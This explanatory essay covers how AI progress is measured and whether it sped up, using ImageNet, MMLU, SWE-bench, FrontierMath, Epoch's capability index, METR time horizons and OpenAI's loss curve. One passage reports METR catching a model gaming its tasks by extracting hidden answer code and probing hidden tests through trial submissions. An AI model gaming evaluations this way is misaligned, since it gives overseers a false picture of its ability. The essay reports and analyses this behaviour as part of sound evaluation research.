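In the contest's first two years, most entrants wrote rules for extracting edges and textures from a picture, and used learning only to sort pictures by those features. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network that learned the features as well. It had 60 million parameters and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. AlexNet won, and the runner-up's error was 26 per cent, about the same as that of the previous year's winner. Most entrants were soon using neural networks, which is why accounts of modern AI often start in 2012.

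The usual figure for human error, 5.1 per cent, comes from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 pictures. A second person, with less practice, got 12 per cent wrong. Programs beat Karpathy's figure in 2015, and the contest ended in 2017. By then the benchmark was *saturated*, meaning the best systems scored so close to the maximum that researchers could learn little from the remaining differences.

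Researchers had used the same pictures for so many years that they might also have built programs that suited those pictures in particular. Recht and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new photographs in the same way as the originals. With one guess per picture, the programs' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. But programs that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, so the progress was real even though the scores had been too high.

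### Knowledge, programming and mathematics

Language models needed different tests. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. GPT-3 got 44 per cent right. That is less than it sounds, because each question has four possible answers and pure guessing earns 25 per cent. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

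k + (1 − k) / 4,

so GPT-3 in effect knew about a quarter of them. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in March 2023, which by the same formula means it knew about 82 per cent. Hendrycks's team had estimated that experts, each answering in their own field, would average about 90 per cent. The best models passed that mark in 2024.

At high scores, faults in the test matter as much as the models' ability. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists three kinds: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading mistakes, such as marking "4.00" wrong when the answer is "4". A 2024 recheck of MMLU estimated that 6.5 per cent of its questions had errors. A model that scores 93 per cent may therefore be as good as one that scores 95.

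SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests programming with 2,294 real problems from public Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a user's description of what is wrong. It writes a change and passes if the project's own tests succeed. Claude 2, the best model at launch, solved 2 per cent. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers remove unclear and unfair problems, which left 500, known as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33 per cent of those, and by November 2025 the best score was above 80 per cent.

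Programmers had already fixed all the problems in SWE-bench, though nobody measured a human score on it. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that about nine in ten of the Verified problems would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited problems that models often failed and found that more than half had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, since the projects are public.

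To avoid such leaks, Epoch AI asked mathematicians to write new, unpublished problems for FrontierMath, which it launched in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model being tested can run Python code and use up to a million tokens, and a program checks its answer. FrontierMath has a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller, harder set, Tier 4.

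At the launch, no model solved more than 2 per cent of the problems. The best score was about 41 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's comparison of that year's forecasts with the results. By September 2026 it was 94 per cent, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In a contest Epoch AI held in 2025, teams of mathematicians and strong students had four and a half hours for 23 of the problems, and the average team solved 19 per cent. People would have done much better with more time and the right specialists.

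| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Human level | Largely solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest (2010) | 72% | About 95% (one trained person) | 2015 |
| MMLU (2020) | 44% | About 90% (estimate for experts) | 2024 |
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2% | Not measured | Late 2025 (Verified version) |
| FrontierMath (2024) | Under 2% | 19% (average team, limited time) | Mid-2026 |

The rise from 41 to 94 per cent on FrontierMath was partly due to a change in the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42 per cent of the test. If models could not get credit for correct answers to any of these problems, the highest possible score before June would have been about 58 per cent. The real limit was probably higher, since some of the errors may not have affected the answer. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*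 reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent on Tiers 1–3 in March, which may have been closer to the limit than anyone realised. Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the corrected version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). All models scored higher on the corrected version than before, but their ranking hardly changed.

FrontierMath also has a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for it and has all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, along with the solutions to 237 of them. If OpenAI had trained its models on those solutions, the models should do worse on the other 53 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did do worse, solving 52 per cent of the 237 and 42 per cent of the 53. But on Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those OpenAI did not. Epoch AI considered neither gap statistically significant, and because the gaps are in opposite directions, they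 are poor evidence of cheating.

Developers can train for a test without seeing its questions by producing thousands of practice problems in the same style. The score then rises faster than the broader ability it is supposed to measure. Scores also depend on how the test is run. The Decoder reported that the same model scored anywhere from 74 to 80 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, depending on the settings, and that the effect was larger on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, where the model works through other software. A review of more than 440 benchmarks found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, but none of these faults could explain a rise from 2 per cent to 94 per cent.

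### One scale for many tests

A saturated benchmark can't show any further progress, and a very hard one shows hardly any at first. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. It borrows a method from school testing that allows examiners to compare pupils who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

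score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is the model's ability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes as ability rises above or falls below the difficulty.

The first ARC-AGI test, which uses coloured grids, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. GPT-5's ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by 0.21 gives 0.966, which the formula converts to an expected score of 72 per cent. WeirdML, a test of programming for unusual machine learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08.

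| Model | ECI | Expected on ARC-AGI | Expected on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 99% | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI, close to what the formula predicts. ARC-AGI separates models sharply around an ECI of 145 but is useless for comparing them at 166, where WeirdML scores can still rise.

Epoch AI estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit a large table of scores. Models from the years in between connect old tests with new ones, even if no single model has an informative score on both. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

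The formula also shows why early progress on a hard test is easy to underrate. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes 7 ECI points, almost as many as the 8 needed to go from 10 to 20 per cent, while going from 10 to 12 per cent takes only 2. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he used to treat a jump from 2 to 4 per cent as equal to one from 10 to 12.

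The levels below come mostly from Epoch AI's data on the leading models. The intervals are ranges that Epoch AI calculates have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96 | 86–103 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
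| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | – |

From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the best ECI score rose by 40 points. A gain of that size multiplies the odds of success by about 25 on WeirdML and by about 4,400 on ARC-AGI. The practical effect of a 40-point gain therefore depends on the benchmark, and equal steps on the scale represent equal improvements only if the formula is right. Epoch AI describes ECI values as meaningless on their own and useful only for comparisons.

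An index made of benchmarks inherits their faults, including the effects of training models to the test, which Epoch AI suspects is more common among models with downloadable weights. A single number also hides differences between subjects. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. In software engineering alone, Claude led by 167 to 164.

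### Measuring ability in hours

Time horizons are easier to picture than ECI points. METR, which introduced them in 2025, begins by collecting tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks, such as finding the shell script among four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, speeding up a program for testing financial trades by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip, takes about eight hours.

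METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The model then tries each task six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all. Software scores the results, and staff check for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

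chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and k measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For a task as long as the horizon, t / h is 1 and the chance of success is 50 per cent. This is the same kind of curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of the task's length as the measure of difficulty.

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread on new METR results. These figures imply that k is about 0.81. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 66 per cent of one-hour tasks and 26 per cent of eight-hour ones.

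| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 5 minutes | – |
| o1 | 2024 | About 40 minutes | – |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 to 4.5 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
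| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | – |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is METR's corrected one, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last row comes from Faisal's account of the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon has grown about 70,000-fold since GPT-2. This comparison is very rough because METR measured the two models on different tasks.

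A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work. METR notes that when models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. The human times are for people new to the project, so someone who knows it well would often need less time. Horizons also vary by subject. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

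### Why the longest readings are unreliable

In May 2026 METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. METR (2026) had added tasks in January but acknowledged that few in the set were still hard for the newest models, so one or two results on very long tasks can change the estimate substantially. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the lengths of the longest tasks are often guesses, because nobody timed a person doing them.

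That is why the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than five times the estimate. David Rein of METR called the estimate "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI.

Errors in the task lengths also bias the estimate, because they make success appear to depend less on length and so flatten the fitted curve. For a model that completes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 80 per cent at a shorter task length and to 50 per cent at a longer one. METR (2026) estimated that a correction might shorten the 50 per cent horizons of the best models by about 30 per cent and lengthen their 80 per cent horizons by about 20 per cent, though it could not rule out no change. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction would reduce the 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to about 8.

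Cheating can have an even larger effect. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. R&D World gives the three horizons that METR calculated:

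| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. The first is the most useful, because someone who hires a programmer wants the work done, and cheating on a test doesn't accomplish that. But it may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

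METR's November update addressed the shortage of hard tasks by adding much longer ones and some open-ended work, Newsroom America reported. This makes a measured time horizon of a week more believable than it would have been in the spring. However, timing people on longer tasks is expensive, so METR had to estimate how long they would take.

The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which a user should expect a model to fail one time in five. It is much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, but it has also grown, from 25 minutes for GPT-5 to 3 hours for the best model of April 2026, according to Todd. The gap between the two horizons seems to have widened. GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon was about 5.5 times its 80 per cent horizon, while Claude Opus 4.6's was about 11 times, using the 80 per cent figure that METR first published. METR's suggested correction for errors in task length would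 reduce the 11 to about 7, so much of the apparent widening may come from the method of measurement.

For many jobs, even 80 per cent is far too unreliable. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a marking error, even a perfect model could not score more than 99 per cent.

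### Problems that nobody had solved

Marking a benchmark like FrontierMath requires knowing the answers. Open problems in mathematics have no known answers, so developers cannot train a model on the answers, and there is no maximum score. In 2026 AI settled many such problems besides the Jacobian conjecture.

One was the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs. Erdős found arrangements with slightly more and conjectured that none has many more. For any fixed number d above zero, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1 + d) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed d above zero, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1 + d) pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified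 the proof, according to The Decoder.

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about shapes that contain a needle of length one pointing in every direction. Such a shape can have zero area or volume, but according to the conjecture it must still have the full dimension of the space it is in, so it can't be as thin as a line in the plane or a sheet in ordinary space. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof together with a version in Lean, a proof checker, that was ready a day after the models found the original.

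The third example is the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem concerns operators on a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions. These operators are transformations that respect addition and scaling and never stretch anything by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every such operator keeps some part of the space within itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator that keeps no such part within itself. Proof checkers confirmed a formal version.

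A model can score highly on a test because it has seen similar questions, and a high score shows at best that it can do what some people can already do. These three results show that AI can find proofs that specialists had sought for decades without success. They do not show how often it can do so, since failed attempts are rarely reported. OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems and in October reported solutions or progress on 372 of them (about 9 per cent). That rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose and how much counts as progress.

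In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom try to measure the rate more strictly. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on a website of Erdős's problems, for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help and on a budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that some of the first open problems AI solved were also Erdős's, but that before this benchmark people had tracked such solutions only informally. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems tested, scored 3 per cent by solving two problems that had still been open in August.

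## Has progress sped up, or has it only been fast?

Progress can be fast for years without getting faster. Chess programs improved at a fairly steady rate of about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, passing the best human players along the way. A claim that AI has sped up since 2024 therefore needs evidence that the rate of improvement has risen, not just a list of new records.

### Steady growth and acceleration

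Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced METR's time horizons, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth every year. This growth looks like acceleration on an ordinary graph, because each year adds more minutes than the last, but it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Researchers test for acceleration by checking whether that line has become steeper, meaning that the doubling time has shrunk.

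The table shows the difference for an imaginary series of models that starts with a horizon of five minutes.

| | Doubling every 7 months throughout | Doubling every 3.5 months after year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Year 1 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Year 2 | 54 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Year 3 | 2.9 hours | 9.7 hours |
| Year 4 | 9.7 hours | 104 hours |

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows by 11 minutes in the first year and by almost 7 hours in the fourth, but progress has not accelerated in this sense because the doubling time is unchanged. If the doubling time halves, the horizon's annual growth rises from 3.3-fold to more than tenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's newer estimates, describes such a halving as twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

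The ECI needs no logarithm, because each point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. A gain of eight points multiplies a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by about 5.4, whatever its starting score, so gaining eight points every year counts as steady progress. But ability has no known natural unit, and on a different scale the same record could appear to speed up or slow down.

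### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of rate in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, the test of unusual machine learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each. The simplest is a single straight line. Another has separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third is a line that can bend once, at whatever date fits best. The other five curve upwards throughout, some gently and some steeply. The most extreme is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

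A flexible curve can overfit past data, as the one through the three faulty thermometer readings did, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date, compared its predictions with the scores of models released in the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

On three of the four measures, all but WeirdML, the single straight line did worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. The pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate. It also could not tell whether progress had stepped up once to a faster, steady rate or would keep accelerating, although the two would produce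 very different results within a few years.

Companies also release models more often than they used to, which can look like faster progress if each release counts as one data point. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with daily values filled in between releases, and its main conclusions did not change. It also repeated the analysis using only the numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

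The result is good evidence that something changed in 2024, but weaker evidence than three independent measures would provide. The three measures cover many of the same models and mostly test the same subjects, so a fault in how developers or testers handle those subjects could affect them all. One known fault probably hid some recent progress. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath, and the study came out two months before Epoch AI corrected the errors in that benchmark. Faulty problems lower high scores more than low ones.

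### Why there are two pairs of ECI rates

Epoch AI has published two comparisons of ECI growth that seem to disagree. In one, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, which Epoch AI calls a 90 per cent acceleration. In the other, the rate is 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

The figures 8 and 15 come from dividing the record by date, and 6 and 14 come from dividing it by kind of model. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5, the last non-reasoning model to set a record for its kind, scored 137.6 in February 2025, a gain of 11.4 points in almost two years, or about 6 a year. The early rate is higher in the division by date because that data starts in December 2021 and includes the rise to GPT-4.

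The later part of the single line is also steeper because it includes the jump from non-reasoning to reasoning models. When o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, the best non-reasoning model had 135.2. A single line through the best scores includes that 7.5-point difference in its slope, whereas separate lines leave it as a gap. The jump probably also explains why the break falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. A line that bends but has no gap must steepen early to reach the scores of late 2024. The single line's slopes of 8 and then 15 are closer to what someone who always used the best model available experienced, but the separate lines' slopes of 6 and 14 are more useful for understanding what changed.

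The ECI shows no further acceleration since then. The best score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September is close to the same trend line.

The companies sped up at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, points out that the acceleration that year came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's came in late 2025. In Epoch AI's scores, the best Claude model gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using Anthropic's own version of the index, although Anthropic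 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives METR's estimate in its headline.

If each company roughly doubled its pace once, at different times, the best available score has not doubled its pace twice. By late 2025, the leading score had already been rising at its new rate for a year, but people who know only Anthropic's record could easily think the whole field accelerated then.

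### How fast do time horizons double?

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the original set of 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, first task set | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

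Both task sets give shorter doubling times for more recent models. For models from 2023 onwards, METR's 95 per cent interval on the enlarged set is 107 to 161 days, compared with 162 to 223 days for the original estimate over the whole period. The estimate of 89 days is the least certain, because METR tested only 14 models on the enlarged set and some of those came out before 2024.

Changing the tasks alone made progress look faster. The measured horizon of the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. The doubling time between the two therefore fell from 188 days to 148. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. People were timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and METR estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are too long, and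 more so for longer tasks, they would make recent growth look faster than it was.

Errors that affect all horizons equally matter much less. If every horizon were twice as long as METR estimates, the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent.

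ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown even faster than METR reports.

Estimates of the growth rate are also more reliable over longer periods. METR (2026) warned in January that its error bars had typically been a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. From GPT-2 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled more than 12 times, so an error of one doubling changes the average rate by less than a tenth. Between two models released three months apart, the same error could account for all the apparent progress.

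Another problem is that a tenfold increase in length doesn't always make a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly rose with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed this range during 2024, from GPT-4o's horizon of about 5 minutes in May to o1's of about 40 minutes in December, so part of that year's jump probably comes from the uneven scale.

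Growth outside the easy stretch still points to a speed-up. The horizon doubled every six or seven months between GPT-2 in 2019 (2 seconds) and GPT-4 in March 2023 (three and a half minutes). It doubled in just under four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (60 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 that November (320 minutes). This comparison uses only a few models, and METR never ran GPT-2 on the enlarged task set, but Fithian's objection does not apply to most of it.

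There is no clear sign that doubling times have shortened again. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update, which used longer tasks, found some abilities still growing exponentially, meaning that their doubling time stayed constant. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a 40-hour working week, horizons have grown 11-fold since GPT-5 and doubled about every four months. This figure is rough because METR has changed the tasks again.

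### OpenAI's loss curve

The loss in pretraining offers a check that does not depend on test questions. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models on its held-out program code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that OpenAI credits with groundbreaking results in mathematics. Since log-perplexity is an average of −ln p, e^(−0.99) gives the typical probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the right token, which is 37 per cent. For GPT-4 it is 40 per cent, and for the recent model 47. (These are geometric means, which a few very bad guesses pull down sharply.)

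Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would give the right token a probability of about 50 per cent. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

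The figure of seven is partly due to a long period in the middle of the record when log-perplexity barely moved. The slow line covers that period as well as the earlier fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's o3, released two years after GPT-4, still had a log-perplexity of 0.902. If GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, as in Epoch AI's data, the earlier fall took a year and was about half as fast as the fall in 2026. The recent improvement is therefore exceptional compared with 2023 to 2025, but much less so compared with the year before GPT-4.

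### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

A small test set could make the overall level misleading. It is less likely to create a bend in the trend by chance, because every model predicts the same code, and a set that happens to be easy is easy for all of them. The set could still favour some models over others. Raschka mentions that developers are still working out how much code to include in training, and a newer model trained on more code could do much better on this set without improving as much on other text.

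Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the published figures may not account for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4 reads a file as 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 910, but its average rises to 1.01. The switch could therefore have hidden some real improvement after GPT-4, making the slow years look slower than they were and exaggerating the bend. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

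Developers can also change the figure on purpose. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December and objected to using loss alone as a limit on development, partly because loss depends on the training mix and the evaluation format. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time. But each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, not their levels.

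Ord's worry is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure of seven. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is much harder to dismiss, since it is almost twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models that users could easily tell apart. Another company could help settle the matter by measuring old and new models on a large, varied set of text that none of them was trained on.

### When ability rises but loss doesn't

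Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage lists several of the examples, with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI:

| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted code equally well, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than any of the others, but it scored 12 points lower than o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses on Anthropic's own measure, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

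Anyone who followed only the loss in 2024 would have missed the speed-up that Epoch AI found. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov uses models with downloadable weights to estimate how much progress the loss misses in general. Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, the ECI rises 52 per cent as fast as it does for the best open models, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Results were similar for program code, web pages and other text. This suggests that the loss misses roughly half the progress of these models, though the share may differ at the leading companies.

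In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss fell steeply while the ECI stayed on the trend line it had followed since 2024. METR's own index, the MCI, showed no break either. On December 5, METR proposed that this could be because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Log-perplexity measures one prediction at a time, whereas a benchmark usually lets a reasoning model write at length. Better use of those extra tokens could raise an index while the loss stays flat. If these gains slowed just as prediction improved, the index could keep rising at the same rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports.

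Several measures of ability support the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024. The claim that it sped up in 2026 depends on one company's measurements of loss on its own code, and so far the broad indices do not confirm it.

### Mostly mathematics and programming

Even the measures that agree with each other cover a narrow range of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and OpenAI's loss curve is for code. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures but points out that they concentrate on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and both have answers that a computer can check. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

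WeirdML is an exception to the acceleration, even though it also tests programming. A model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. If that is right, the acceleration doesn't extend even to all of programming. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change.

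For work that requires judgment, nobody has a long enough record to tell whether progress has sped up. METR reported that its staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful. This shows that the models' ability was low, but not that progress is slow. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports.

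Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues more directly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the usual charts overstate the trend. He uses OpenAI's figures for time horizons, the length of real tasks that its models complete inside the company. At 80 per cent success, these horizons grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. By October the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. Naam compares the internal figures with extrapolations rather than with horizons METR measured, and four months is a short time for estimating a trend. The comparison still shows why a doubling time from well-defined software tasks should not be applied to all work.

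### The slow year after GPT-4

Part of the acceleration in 2024 comes from the slow period just before it. In Epoch AI's older data, the best ECI score rose from 109 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. Over the next 13 months it rose only 1.5 points. The rate since 2024 is far higher than in those 13 months but only slightly higher than in the period before them.

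The early scores are too uncertain to show whether progress has sped up. GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116, and if its true score was 116, the rise to GPT-4 was only about 8 points a year. METR's record is more useful because it begins in 2019. It shows a similar lull, with GPT-4o's horizon only a minute or two longer than GPT-4's after 14 months. But progress was also slower before the lull than it has been since, so it has probably sped up rather than just returned to its earlier rate.

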